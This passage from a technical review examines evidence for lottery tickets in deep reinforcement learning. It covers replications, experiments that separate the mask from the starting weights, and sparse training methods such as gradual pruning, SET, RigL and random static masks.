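Three repeats are few for reinforcement learning, where two runs of the same agent can end with very different scores, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge the high variance on Atari. If winning and random tickets each have three scores with the same standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s√(2/3), or 0.82s. The difference must then be about 2.78 standard errors, or 2.3s, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The plots show bands of one standard deviation around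 each average, so two bands that just fail to touch have averages about 2s apart, which is not significant. A gap that persists across many rounds is more convincing, though the rounds are not independent, because each mask is a subset of the previous one. In a master's thesis discussed below, Debes judged that tickets were not significantly better than random ones on four of the nine Atari games.

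The shared settings make it harder to interpret the results on games where tickets beat the full network. Nobody tuned the learning rate for Berzerk or Qbert, so the full network may have performed well below its best. Ma and colleagues would call a ticket that beats such a network a secondary prize. On Berzerk, random tickets also improved in the early rounds, so part of the gain there probably came from the network being smaller, regardless of which weights it kept.

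The pruning curves also depend on both the quality of the ticket and how oversized the network was before pruning. If a game needs only a tiny network, a random ticket does well at every sparsity tested, and a good ticket can't do much better. Yu and colleagues suspect that this happened on Krull, where 20 rounds of pruning were not enough to make random tickets fail. Krull is therefore not evidence against winning tickets, and a large gap between winning and random tickets on Assault doesn't show that its ticket is better than Krull's. Testing several network sizes per game would have separated the two effects.

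A random ticket differs from a winning ticket in its mask, its starting weights and the share of weights left in each layer. Yu and colleagues did not investigate which of these differences caused the performance gap. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) pointed this out in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then studied the question with other algorithms.

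### Student replications with value-based agents

Three student theses repeated the test on agents that rely on learned action values. They are minor evidence because they use mostly small tasks and are not fully independent. Matthia Sabatelli supervised the two from Groningen and introduced the third student to the topic.

The largest test is in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Debes, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Liège. It covers two off-policy algorithms. Double DQN has no actor and uses a second network to avoid overestimating values. Soft actor-critic trains an actor and two value networks, and gives the actor a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The tasks ranged from CartPole to a simulated four-legged walker, and included MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. Debes pruned the networks over 31 rounds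 until 0.1% of the weights remained, usually with five runs per task.

On every combination of task and algorithm, winning tickets beat random ones at at least one of the 31 sparsities. That is a lenient criterion, although Debes describes the gaps as large. Some tickets also beat the unpruned agent, mainly on MinAtar. This generally happened on tasks where the unpruned agent had not reached the maximum reward, and Debes suggests that it was undertrained.

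Debes also varied the procedure:

- Rewinding helped on some tasks and never hurt. Vischer and colleagues had found it unnecessary.
- Ranking weights across the whole network usually kept tickets working at higher sparsity than pruning each layer equally, sometimes by a wide margin. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.
- Pruning in 5 or 10 larger steps already produced much of the advantage over random tickets on several tasks, but 31 steps held up best.

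The bachelor's thesis by Kosters, in *On the presence of Winning Tickets in Reinforcement Learning*, has more repeats and a clearer measure. Kosters trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 units on CartPole and Acrobot, using three algorithms: DQN, Double DQN and DQV, which learns the value of situations and of actions in separate networks. Each was pruned in three ways, which made 18 experiments with 20 runs each. Kosters recorded when a ticket's average score fell more than 10 points below the full network's on CartPole, or more than 25 points below it on Acrobot. The table gives the share of weights left at that point when pruning ranked all the weights together:

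| Task and algorithm | Winning ticket | Random ticket |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| CartPole, Double DQN | 10.7% | 21.0% |
| CartPole, DQV | 8.6% | 21.0% |
| Acrobot, DQN | 13.4% | 26.2% |
| Acrobot, Double DQN | 16.8% | 26.2% |
| Acrobot, DQV | 21.0% | 26.2% |

In all 18 experiments, winning tickets withstood more pruning than random ones before failing. The narrowest gap on Acrobot was a single round of pruning, with the winning ticket failing at 21.0% of weights remaining and the random one at 26.2%. The networks are also tiny, and the one for CartPole has 768 weights, so a ticket that fails at 10.7% has about 80 connections left.

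In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, another Groningen bachelor's thesis, Bornemann found that over five runs, DQN tickets did not do significantly better than random tickets on CartPole (p = 0.66) or Acrobot (p = 0.87). Tickets did beat random tickets on CartPole with deep SARSA (p = 0.02), which is similar to DQN but learns from the action the agent actually takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value.

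The negative results provide little evidence about iterative magnitude pruning, because Bornemann's pseudocode doesn't match the description of the method. The pseudocode prunes the trained full network directly to each sparsity level, which is one-shot pruning. It also saves the weights used for resetting only after that network has finished training. If the program followed the pseudocode, the "tickets" started from fully trained weights, and the experiment compared random tickets with ordinary pruning and retraining.

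### More recent tests

In *Lottery Tickets in Evolutionary Optimization*, Lange and Sprekeler (2023) ran the full procedure on agents that learn without gradients, which normally determine the direction in which each weight changes. An evolution strategy keeps an average network and a spread for each weight, uses them to sample many variants, tests each one, and shifts the average towards those that earned the most reward. They tried three such strategies on nine simulated control tasks and three image tasks, with five runs each, and pruned 20% of the remaining weights per round.

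Winning tickets beat random tickets in most settings, by a large margin on the simple pendulum task and a much smaller one on harder tasks such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. A different pruning rule, which ranks each weight by |θ|/σ, its average size divided by its spread, did better still. This ranking removes weights that could vary widely without affecting the reward.

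The tickets from evolution strategies also bear on the stability explanation of rewinding. They trained well even though separate runs of the same ticket settled in different regions of solutions, so their success does not depend on starting weights that lead every run to the same region.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full ticket procedure on an agent whose weights all start from random values. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) includes only the papers by Yu and Vischer on reinforcement learning, and in February 2026 Adewuyi and colleagues add only one more, from 2022. Recent work addresses other questions, such as what happens when an agent's image-processing layers stay frozen at random values. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the trained layers of such agents become sparse without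 any pruning.

### Support for the strict claim

The best support for the strict claim comes from small tasks. Kosters's CartPole tickets nearly matched the full network, staying within 10 points out of a maximum of 200, until between 5.5% and 10.7% of the weights remained, depending on the algorithm and pruning method. The 25-point allowance on Acrobot is much looser, because a competent agent there scores around −100. Vischer and colleagues also report that agents on three simulated-robot tasks trained to full performance with roughly 10% of their weights.

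The evidence for the speed condition is weaker. Debes stopped training when an agent reached a target reward, and sparser agents tended to take longer to reach it. A ticket can therefore match the full network's final reward and still fail the strict test.

On full Atari games, the evidence for the strict claim comes only from Berzerk and Qbert, each tested with three repeats and a full network that had not been tuned to the game. Yu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that tickets are "a general feature of deep neural network training", and later summaries can make the result sound stronger than it was. Adewuyi and colleagues, for example, define the hypothesis as the existence of sparse subnetworks "matching full-model performance" and then cite Yu and colleagues as extending it to reinforcement learning. On Atari, Yu and colleagues mostly showed that a winning ticket beats a random one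 on many games.

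## Experiments that separate the mask from the starting weights

Vischer and colleagues separately varied the mask, the starting weights and the share of weights kept in each layer to see what makes a winning ticket better than a random one. In most of their agents, most of the benefit came from the mask.

They ran iterative magnitude pruning on agents trained with either DQN or PPO (proximal policy optimization), an on-policy method that trains an actor and a critic and limits how far one update can shift the policy. They ranked the weights across all layers and did not use rewinding. The tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, four simulated robots, several Atari and MinAtar games, and a small navigation game of their own.

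### Four versions of one sparse agent

At each level of sparsity, Vischer and colleagues compared the ticket with three altered versions of the same size:

| Version | Mask | Starting weights | Share kept in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ticket | From pruning | Original values | From pruning |
| Shuffled weights | From pruning | Original values, shuffled within each layer | From pruning |
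| Shuffled mask and weights | Shuffled within each layer | Original values, shuffled within each layer | From pruning |
| Random ticket | Random | Fresh random values | Not preserved |

Each version lacks something that the version above it has, so the drop in reward from one row to the next shows how much that thing contributed. If shuffling the weights lowers the reward, the ticket needed particular values on particular connections. A further drop after shuffling the mask means that it mattered which connections survived within a layer. Any remaining difference from the random ticket reflects how pruning divided the surviving weights among the layers. This last comparison isn't exact, because the random ticket also gets newly drawn weights, while the shuffled versions reuse the starting weights of connections that survived pruning. Frankle and Carbin found that in most layers of their digit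 network, connections that started with larger weights were more likely to survive.

In most fully connected agents, shuffling the weights reduced the reward only slightly, while shuffling the mask as well made the reward fall at much lower sparsity. This held for both algorithms and across very different tasks. Vischer and colleagues averaged 5 to 15 runs per condition and scored each run by its best checkpoint. This makes the results less sensitive to the instability of reinforcement learning, but it also hides runs that collapsed late in training.

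On some of the simulated robots, agents with a shuffled mask did worse than random tickets, even though shuffling preserved the share of weights that pruning had kept in each layer. On these tasks the researchers had pruned the actor and the critic together, so pruning also decided how to split the remaining weights between the two networks. Shuffled masks did better when the researchers pruned only the actor, but still worse than random tickets.

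Starting weights mattered more in agents with convolutional layers. This was true on Atari, and on two of the four MinAtar games, Asterix and Space Invaders, when the networks learned to copy an expert's value estimates. To save compute, Vischer and colleagues trained each Atari agent for only 2.5 million frames per pruning round. Full-length Atari experiments commonly use 200 million, so the Atari result describes agents early in training.

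The lottery idea suggests that larger networks should yield better tickets because they hold more possible winners. Vischer and colleagues varied the size of the starting network on CartPole, Acrobot and the navigation game. For the same number of remaining weights, larger networks did not give better tickets, and smaller ones often held up better. The researchers suspect that a side effect of the usual starting weights, described below, kept the larger networks from reaching their potential. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that these tickets win by a lucky draw.

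### Copying an expert and learning by trial and error

To test whether magnitude pruning does more damage when the training data shift, Vischer and colleagues also pruned networks trained by behavioral cloning. In this method, a trained expert agent plays the game, and a student network learns to match the expert's action probabilities in the same situations. The expert never changes, so the student's data come from a fixed source and the student doesn't need to explore.

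The students withstood more pruning than the agents that learned by trial and error, on both the classic control tasks and the simulated robots. In both groups, most of the ticket's benefit came from the mask. Vischer and colleagues conclude that an agent needs extra weights to cope with exploration and with data that shift as it learns.

The design can't support so specific a conclusion, because cloning also removes a third difficulty. A reinforcement learning agent often receives its reward long after the action that earned it, and has to work out which action deserves the credit. Its estimates are noisy, especially early in training. The student instead gets the expert's probabilities for every action in each situation. Sparse networks may learn less well from noisy targets, even when the data stay fixed. Vischer and colleagues list credit assignment among the possible causes and leave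 separating them to future work.

Two other designs would help separate the causes. In one, the student would choose its own actions while the expert supplied the correct action in every situation the student reached. This keeps the shifting data but removes the noisy credit assignment. In the other, an agent would learn from rewards in a fixed record of expert play, which keeps the noisy credit assignment but removes the exploration and the shift. A gap that appeared in only one design would suggest that the factor kept in that design causes it.

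Some evidence suggests that noisy value estimates hurt sparse agents in particular. *RLx2* (2022) compared four ways of training sparse agents on a simple pendulum-balancing task and found that performance depended both on adapting the connections during training and on making the value estimates more reliable. The method therefore computes value targets from several steps of reward and uses a replay buffer that changes size. None of the four agents copied an expert, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between the students and the trial-and-error agents comes from noisy value estimates.

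The gap may also depend on the choice of tasks. An earlier abstract of the same paper by Vischer and colleagues, in the ICLR listing, reported that copying agents and reinforcement learning agents could be pruned to the same sparsity. It mentions only a visual navigation task and a classic control task.

### What the mask removes

To find out what made the masks useful, Vischer and colleagues examined the first layer of their fully connected agents. Once pruning removes all of an input's connections to this layer, the agent no longer receives that input.

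A CartPole agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Pruning removed both cart inputs and kept both pole inputs, and agents given only the pole inputs still learned the task. Vischer and colleagues explain this with Newton's laws, under which the pole falls the same way regardless of the cart's position or constant velocity. This explanation ignores that the game also ends if the cart leaves the track, but the agents evidently didn't drift that far. On Acrobot, pruning kept only the angular velocities of the two links and dropped the sines and cosines of their angles.

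The mask determines which inputs reach the network, which can explain why shuffling the mask does so much more harm than shuffling the weights. Suppose pruning leaves 40 connections in the first layer of a CartPole agent, 20 from the pole's angle and 20 from its angular velocity. If the starting weights are shuffled among those 40 connections, the agent still gets the two inputs it needs. Shuffling the mask spreads the 40 connections over all four inputs, so about half of them carry information that the agent doesn't need.

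A random mask almost never deletes an input. If the first hidden layer has 64 units and keeps 10% of its connections, a given input has about a 1 in 850 chance (0.9⁶⁴) of losing all of its connections. But with about 10% of the whole network's weights left, iterative pruning had cut the inputs from 22 to 11 for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, and from 28 to 22 for Ant, a four-legged one. Both agents still trained to the same level as the dense networks.

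The clearest results came from the navigation game, in which an agent moves on a grid of 10 by 20 cells, collecting coins and avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. The network receives six maps of the grid, one for each type of object, for a total of 1,200 inputs. The enemies patrol only certain gaps in the wall, and pruning removed the enemy-map inputs for cells they can never enter. When Vischer and colleagues trained a dense network on only the inputs that pruning had kept, it learned as fast as a dense network trained on all 1,200.

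Some of the deletions on MinAtar were subtler:

- In Space Invaders, pruning removed enemy bullets more than one step away from the agent, because it only has to dodge a bullet that is about to hit.
- In Freeway, where the agent crosses a road, the map of the slowest cars lost the most connections and kept only the cells the agent needs in order to react in time.
- In Breakout, pruning removed the bottom row from the ball's map, because the game is over once the ball gets there.

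The dense network learned equally fast without the deleted inputs, which shows that they were useless. It doesn't show that deleting them is why a ticket beats its shuffled version. Useless inputs could still do more harm to a sparse network, because they would take up some of its few connections. A direct test would keep the deleted inputs deleted and shuffle the rest of the mask. If that agent matched the full ticket, input selection would explain the mask's whole advantage. None of the four versions does this, and Vischer and colleagues leave open whether their interpretation applies to the deeper layers.

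One of their checks suggests the masks do more than drop irrelevant inputs. They multiplied the 1,200 inputs of the navigation game by a fixed random matrix, so every new input mixed information from all the cells and none was irrelevant by itself. The mask still contributed most of the ticket's benefit. Pruning could still delete some of the mixed inputs as redundant, but it could no longer delete an input just because an enemy never enters a certain cell.

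Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested input selection more directly. They padded the observations of four simulated-robot tasks with random noise, so that noise made up as much as 99% of the inputs. For HalfCheetah, this raised the number of inputs from 17 to 1,700. Their agents began with a random first layer that was 80% sparse. Every 1,000 steps, the training algorithm removed the weakest 5% of that layer's connections and grew the same number in random places. With 98% noise, standard dense agents failed to learn a decent policy on three of the tasks, while the sparse agents succeeded.

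These agents had no mask from an earlier training run and no lucky starting weights to return to, so connecting to the right inputs was enough to produce the gain. The advantage was smaller or absent when Grooten and colleagues added no noise inputs, however, and most real observations contain few inputs as useless as pure noise.

### A bias from the scale of the starting weights

Whether pruning finds the useless inputs depends partly on how large the weights are at the start. Kaiming initialization, a common method, keeps signals roughly the same size as they pass through the network. It usually draws each weight with standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer, so layers with fewer inputs start with larger weights.

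In a CartPole agent with 128 units in each hidden layer, the first layer has 4 inputs and its initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.71, while the next layer has 128 inputs and a standard deviation of 0.125. Magnitude pruning ranks all the weights together, so a weight from the useless cart position can outrank a useful weight in the next layer because it started out larger. The useless inputs then survive many rounds of pruning. In the navigation game the bias is reversed, because the first layer has 1,200 inputs, so its weights start with a standard deviation of 0.04 and are pruned quickly.

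Vischer and colleagues fixed the problem by dividing the first layer's starting weights by ten. In the CartPole example, this lowers the standard deviation to 0.07, slightly below that of the next layer, and pruning then found the two pole inputs within a few rounds. Smaller divisors separated the inputs more slowly, while larger ones caused too much of the first layer to be pruned. Xavier initialization, which is also common, did not cause the problem. It sets the standard deviation to √(2/(n + m)), where m is the number of units in the layer, which gives 0.12 for the first layer and 0.09 for the next.

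The share of weights that a ticket keeps in each layer therefore depends partly on the initialization scheme, so it is weaker evidence about the task than it seems. This bias can't explain which inputs pruning kept within a layer, because all the weights in a layer start at the same scale.

### Why image classifiers behave differently

Starting weights clearly mattered in Frankle and Carbin's digit classifier, which was also fully connected. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest error on held-out data 2.5 times as fast as the same mask with fresh random weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. Drawing the new weights from the values that survived pruning barely helped. Vischer and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the weights, which did little harm in most of their fully connected agents.

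The digit classifier did show signs of input selection. Its mask, even with fresh weights, beat a random mask of the same size, whereas in convolutional classifiers the two did about equally well. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the digit classifier's mask helped because the digits sit in the middle of the picture, so connections to the edge pixels, which carry little information, matter less. A convolutional filter scans the whole picture and can't specialize in one part. This may also be why the mask alone explained less in the convolutional agents.

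Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that a ticket with redrawn weights could still train well if each weight kept its original sign. The exact starting values may therefore matter less than they seem to, even in image classifiers. Shuffling the weights within a layer also scrambles most of the signs, so the fully connected agents mostly didn't need the original signs either.

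Why would a mask fail with new weights? Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, argue that the hidden units are in the wrong order. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so two networks trained from different random weights may put the same feature in different units. A mask made for one network then removes the wrong connections from the other. They trained two dense networks, matched up the units that responded most similarly, and reordered the first network's mask to fit the second. At 90% sparsity, the results in per cent correct were:

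| Network and dataset | Dense network | Ticket | Same mask, new weights | Reordered mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 71.1 | 72.5 |

Reordering recovered about 30% of the accuracy lost by changing the weights. Adnan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to imperfect matching, and they found that matching was easier in wider networks.

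An agent's inputs, unlike its hidden units, always come in the same order. For example, the pole's angle is the third number that every CartPole agent receives. A mask that deletes whole inputs therefore fits any set of starting weights, while a pattern of connections between hidden layers fits only the weights it came from. If most of a ticket's benefit in fully connected agents comes from deleting inputs, shuffling the weights should do little harm, which is what Vischer and colleagues found.

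*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared masks made before and after training in image classifiers. Shuffling a mask within each layer or redrawing the starting weights lowered accuracy if the mask was made after training, but not if it was made before. The only useful information in the masks made before training was therefore how much to prune in each layer.

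Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested masks from trained networks on CIFAR-10, using two convolutional networks and ViT-tiny, a small Transformer for images. They trained each network in an ordinary version and in a Bayesian one, where every weight is a probability distribution. In the convolutional networks, redrawing the starting weights or shuffling the mask within each layer gave accuracy close to the ticket's. ViT-tiny needed both its own mask and its own starting weights to do as well as the ticket.

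Kuhn and colleagues' result for convolutional networks may be due to the lack of rewinding. They reset the weights to their initial values, and Frankle and colleagues note that tickets made this way in larger image networks are less accurate and insensitive to both changes. Kuhn and colleagues' error bars also cover only repeated predictions by the same trained model, not variation between training runs. The claim that starting weights matter more in image classification is therefore safest for small networks and for tickets made with rewinding.

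### What a ticket preserves in a toy network

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied networks simple enough that one can tell what each hidden unit computes. The networks learn to evaluate logical formulas that are true if at least one clause is true, and a clause is true if all four of its variables are. After training, a unit that contributes evidence for "true" typically responds positively to all four variables of a clause, while a unit that contributes evidence against it typically responds positively to one variable and negatively to the other three. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes.

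In their account, a ticket preserves places in the network that are already close to a code before training, with at most one of the four signs wrong. They tested this on a network with 32 hidden units by removing half of the 512 weights between the embedding and the hidden units. A random mask gave 73.6% accuracy. A mask based on the trained network, with the weights reset to their original values, gave 76.7%, close to the full network's 77.1%.

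Both masks left 37% of all places close to a code at the start. But of the places that became codes by the end of training, 69% had started out close with the ticket's mask, compared with 55% with the random mask. The ticket's mask had kept the starting weights that were useful in the places where codes would form. When Bebchuk and Shavit redrew the starting weights, a mask from a trained network lost part of its advantage. Training often moved a code to a different hidden unit, so the ticket did not fix which unit would do which job.

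This differs from the fully connected agents, where the mask kept most of its value after the weights were shuffled. The toy network's design may explain why. In the main experiments, an embedding layer mixes the variables before they reach the layer that Bebchuk and Shavit prune, so pruning a weight there can't simply remove a variable. The toy network shows what a ticket can gain when input selection is mostly ruled out. Bebchuk and Shavit are cautious about how far this result extends, comparing it to a cancer cure that works in mice.

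In a fully connected agent, a winning ticket may succeed more by selecting useful inputs than by having lucky starting weights. If so, it should gain little over a random ticket when the task's designer has already removed the unneeded inputs, and its mask should work in a new agent with different random weights. This explanation is weaker for agents that learn from screen images through convolutional layers, where pruning can't delete one region of the screen and the starting weights contributed more.

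## Sparse agents trained without a winning ticket

If a fully connected agent's winning ticket gets most of its advantage from which connections survive, a method that chooses connections with less compute than iterative pruning might work as well. Several groups have trained sparse agents in a single run, without rewinding or a mask from an earlier agent, and in large networks some of these agents beat dense ones.

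### Four ways to get a sparse agent in one run

Gradual magnitude pruning removes a dense network's smallest weights during training, as in Gale and colleagues' Transformers. The usual schedule sets the sparsity at training step t to

s(t) = S × [1 − (1 − (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀))³]

where S is the final sparsity and pruning runs from step t₀ to step t₁. The network is dense before t₀, and its mask stays fixed after t₁. For agents, researchers usually start 20% of the way into training and stop at 80%. With a target of 95%, the network is then 55% sparse after 35% of the training, 83% sparse halfway through and 93.5% sparse after 65%. The cube makes pruning fast at first, when many weights are dispensable, and slow towards the end, when each removal is more likely to hurt.

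A static mask is simpler because the experimenter deletes random weights before the first training step and trains the rest without changing the mask. The remaining weights also start at random values, so this network is a random ticket. The only real choice is how to divide the remaining weights among the layers. The Erdős–Rényi rule, named after a model of random graphs, makes the share kept in each layer proportional to (n + m)/(n × m), where n is the number of inputs to the layer and m is the number of units. For an agent with 17 inputs and 256 units per hidden layer, this ratio is 0.063 for the first layer and 0.0078 for the next. If the second layer keeps 10% of its weights, the first keeps 80%, so the agent can still use most of what it observes. ERK extends the rule to convolutional layers.

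Dynamic sparse training changes the mask as the agent learns but keeps the sparsity constant. In SET (sparse evolutionary training), the experimenter begins with a random mask and then repeats a short cycle:

1. Train for a fixed interval, such as 1,000 steps.
2. Remove a share of the surviving weights, such as the smallest 30%.
3. Add the same number of new connections in random places.

The share of connections replaced shrinks over time, and the mask usually stays fixed for the last fifth of training. RigL, short for "rigged lottery", differs only in how it adds connections. It also calculates gradients for the missing weights and restores those with the largest gradients, because changing them would reduce the error fastest.

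*Dynamic Sparse Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and colleagues, 2021) applied SET to SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3, two off-policy methods that each have an actor and two critics. The sparse agents used half the weights and half the arithmetic of the dense agents but performed better, and they reached the dense agents' performance in 40% to 50% fewer training steps.

### Sparse agents of ordinary size

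Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022), in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared all four methods at sparsities from 50% to 99%. They trained DQN on 15 Atari games, and PPO and SAC on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They repeated each experiment with at least 10 random seeds and averaged the scores after dropping the top and bottom quarter, to limit the influence of extreme runs. They compared each sparse agent with the standard dense network and with a narrower dense network that had about as many weights as the sparse one.

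In almost every task, the sparse agents beat the narrow dense ones, and they lost little performance against the standard dense network up to 80% or 90% sparsity. Gradual pruning usually did best, SET and RigL often fell short of it, and static masks did much worse than all three. These are average results, and they varied widely between tasks. On Ms. Pac-Man and on Humanoid, a simulated person learning to run, dynamic training kept its performance at high sparsity, but on Qbert no sparse method matched the standard dense network at any sparsity. PPO's results varied so much between runs that the methods were hard to rank. The Atari results may also understate sparse training, because Graesser and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the sparse methods there, while the dense agent was already tuned.

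In image classification, RigL consistently beats SET, but in these agents the two did about equally well at most sparsities. Graesser and colleagues suspect that the gradients are too noisy to show which connections are worth adding. For each weight, they divided the average gradient over a batch of training examples by the standard deviation. The ratio fell as low as 0.01, meaning the standard deviation was a hundred times the average, and it was lower in sparser networks and in actors. Training algorithms smooth out such noise by averaging gradients over many steps, but a missing connection has no such average. This explanation fits poorly with one of their own checks, in which smaller batches hurt RigL no more than the other methods, even though smaller batches make gradients noisier.

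Performance also depended on how the weights were divided between actor and critic. A standard SAC agent has 34% of its weights in the actor and 66% in its two critics. Giving the critics only 10% to 20% sharply reduced performance, especially when the agent had few weights in total, but cutting the actor to 10% rarely hurt it. The value function therefore seems harder to represent than the policy. This is useful in practice because an agent needs only its actor after training. Within each network, dividing the weights by ERK worked better than giving every layer the same sparsity.

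### Wider networks

Language models generally improve as they grow, but value-based agents often get worse. Graesser and colleagues had noticed an exception when they replaced DQN's usual convolutional network with a deeper residual network, in which each block's input is added to its output. A 90% pruned version of the residual network beat the dense one. Following up on this result, *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) widened the residual network and then gradually pruned it to 95% sparsity. The paper tested DQN and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, on the same 15 Atari games, with five seeds per game and 40 million frames.

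As the networks became wider, the dense ones did steadily worse and the pruned ones steadily better. The widened, pruned networks scored almost 60% higher than the ordinary dense network for DQN and about 50% higher for Rainbow. The advantage held in a test on 60 Atari games with networks three times the usual width. Tripling the width multiplies the number of weights between two convolutional layers by nine, so 95% pruning leaves about 45% as many as in the ordinary dense network.

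Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether poor tuning explained the dense networks' lower scores. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to network width helped the dense agents, but they still scored below the pruned ones, as they did with larger and smaller batches. Pruned Rainbow agents also outscored dense ones at higher replay ratios, although the pruned agents' scores fell more steeply. The researchers suggest the pruning schedule may need retuning for those ratios.

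The gains depended on the agent and the network:

- With DQN's older convolutional network, pruning brought little improvement, although it did help Rainbow.
- With SAC networks five times as wide as usual, pruning helped on two of five simulated robots, Walker2d and Ant, and made no real difference on the other three.
- PPO showed a similarly mixed pattern.
- In the low-data setting of 100,000 environment steps, pruning brought no gain.

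They also ran a lottery ticket test, in which they took the final mask of a pruned DQN agent, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained again. This agent did worse than both the pruned agent and the dense one, which counts against the simplest form of the ticket procedure. A better ticket may still exist, because the test, like Gale and colleagues', used a mask from a single training run and did not rewind the weights to their values from early in training. The retrained agent was also still improving when training stopped, while the dense agent had begun to decline.

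Another experiment shows that a fixed mask doesn't have to hurt performance. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained DQN for 100 million frames but used the pruning schedule meant for 40 million, so the mask stopped changing after 32 million, while the data kept changing for the remaining two-thirds of training. The agent still performed strongly, and it reached a high score sooner than one pruned throughout the longer run. However, its mask was based on weights that had already undergone substantial training, unlike a mask drawn before training.

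### One random mask, drawn before training

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Ma and colleagues who wrote *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, dropped even that advantage in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They removed weights at random once, before training, divided the remaining weights among the layers by the Erdős–Rényi rule, and kept the mask fixed.

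Their agents used SimBa, a recent network design that combines residual connections with layer normalization, which rescales the network's signals to a standard size. They trained these networks with SAC and with DDPG, a simpler predecessor of TD3, on simulated dogs and humanoids that learn to stand, walk and run. A dog agent observes 223 numbers and controls 38 joint movements, which makes these tasks some of the hardest of their kind. Each result is an average over eight random seeds.

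The default agent has about 4.5 million weights. Doubling its width, to about 17 million weights, improved the dense agent, but further growth made it worse. Ma and colleagues then trained increasingly large sparse networks, each with 17 million trainable weights, and these outperformed the best dense network. They also varied the sparsity from 10% to 90% in networks of 4.5 million and 109 million weights. The large network improved as it became sparser, and on tasks such as Humanoid Walk and Dog Run its returns were up to 40% higher than those of the equally large dense network. The small network gained slightly at low sparsity and did much worse at high sparsity.

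The 40% figure overstates the sparse agents' advantage, because a dense network of 109 million weights is well past the size at which dense agents do best. The comparison at 17 million trainable weights is fairer, and the sparse agents did better there too. Even at 90% sparsity, the large network has about 11 million weights, more than twice as many as the whole default agent.

These agents complicate the tests for winning tickets, because the sparse network is a random ticket and still outperforms the full network. For these agents, only a comparison with random tickets can show whether a particular mask is special. Ma and colleagues did not run iterative magnitude pruning on them, so nobody knows whether a winning ticket would do even better.

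### Why random masks failed in one study and worked in another

The two results on static masks conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Graesser and colleagues found that static masks performed worse than gradual pruning and dynamic training. Ma and colleagues compared static masks with dense networks but not with other sparse methods, so a random static mask can outperform a dense network and still be a worse choice than one that changes during training.

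Network size is probably the main difference. Graesser and colleagues' SAC agents had two hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 220,000 weights across the actor and critics for HalfCheetah. At 90% sparsity, about 22,000 remain, one five-hundredth as many as in Ma and colleagues' large network at the same sparsity. With so few connections, an unlucky random choice of which to keep can leave the network unable to represent a good policy. Ma and colleagues' smaller network, though 20 times the size of each SAC agent, also did badly at high sparsity.

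In *Topology-Aware Revival for Efficient Sparse Training*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison by changing the network's width but not its design. They trained TD3 on Humanoid with plain fully connected networks. At 256 units per layer and 70% sparsity, the better static masks scored about 3% below the dense agent. At 1,024 units and 80% sparsity, the same kinds of static mask beat the dense agent, which had gained little from the extra width. So a static mask can start to improve on dense training as a network grows, even without SimBa's design.

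Network design also matters. Residual connections let signals bypass a layer that lost too many weights, and layer normalization corrects for signals that shrink or grow because a layer has fewer inputs. Both should make a random mask safer, although neither study isolated this effect. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a follow-up from the same group as the SimBa experiments, comes closest to a direct test. It trains each of six network designs in five ways: dense, static sparse, dynamic sparse, sparse gradually becoming dense, and dense gradually becoming sparse. The sparsity was 60%, and the tasks were Dog Run and Humanoid Run.

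The agent in that study has three parts, which learn in different ways, and the best training method differed between them:

| Part of the agent | What it learns from | What helped it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, which summarizes the observations | Predicting what happens next | A good design; dense training was then enough |
| Critic | Its own estimates of future reward | A good design together with dynamic sparse training |
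| Actor | The critic's estimates | A good design together with a static mask |

Without layer normalization, the encoder failed to learn under any training method. Critics of the default size did about equally well with every method. Among larger critics, dense ones without residual connections collapsed, and dynamic training gave the most consistent improvement. The follow-up also reports that an agent combining the three choices learned stably when scaled up to 362 million weights.

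This partly supports both earlier results. Dynamic masks help value learning more than static ones, as Graesser and colleagues found, but the difference appears in large critics and hardly at all in small ones with a strong encoder. Static masks are good enough for actors, which Graesser's group had already found easy to shrink. The evidence comes from two tasks and one algorithm, at a much lower sparsity than the 90% at which static masks did worst.

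### Which connections a fixed mask keeps

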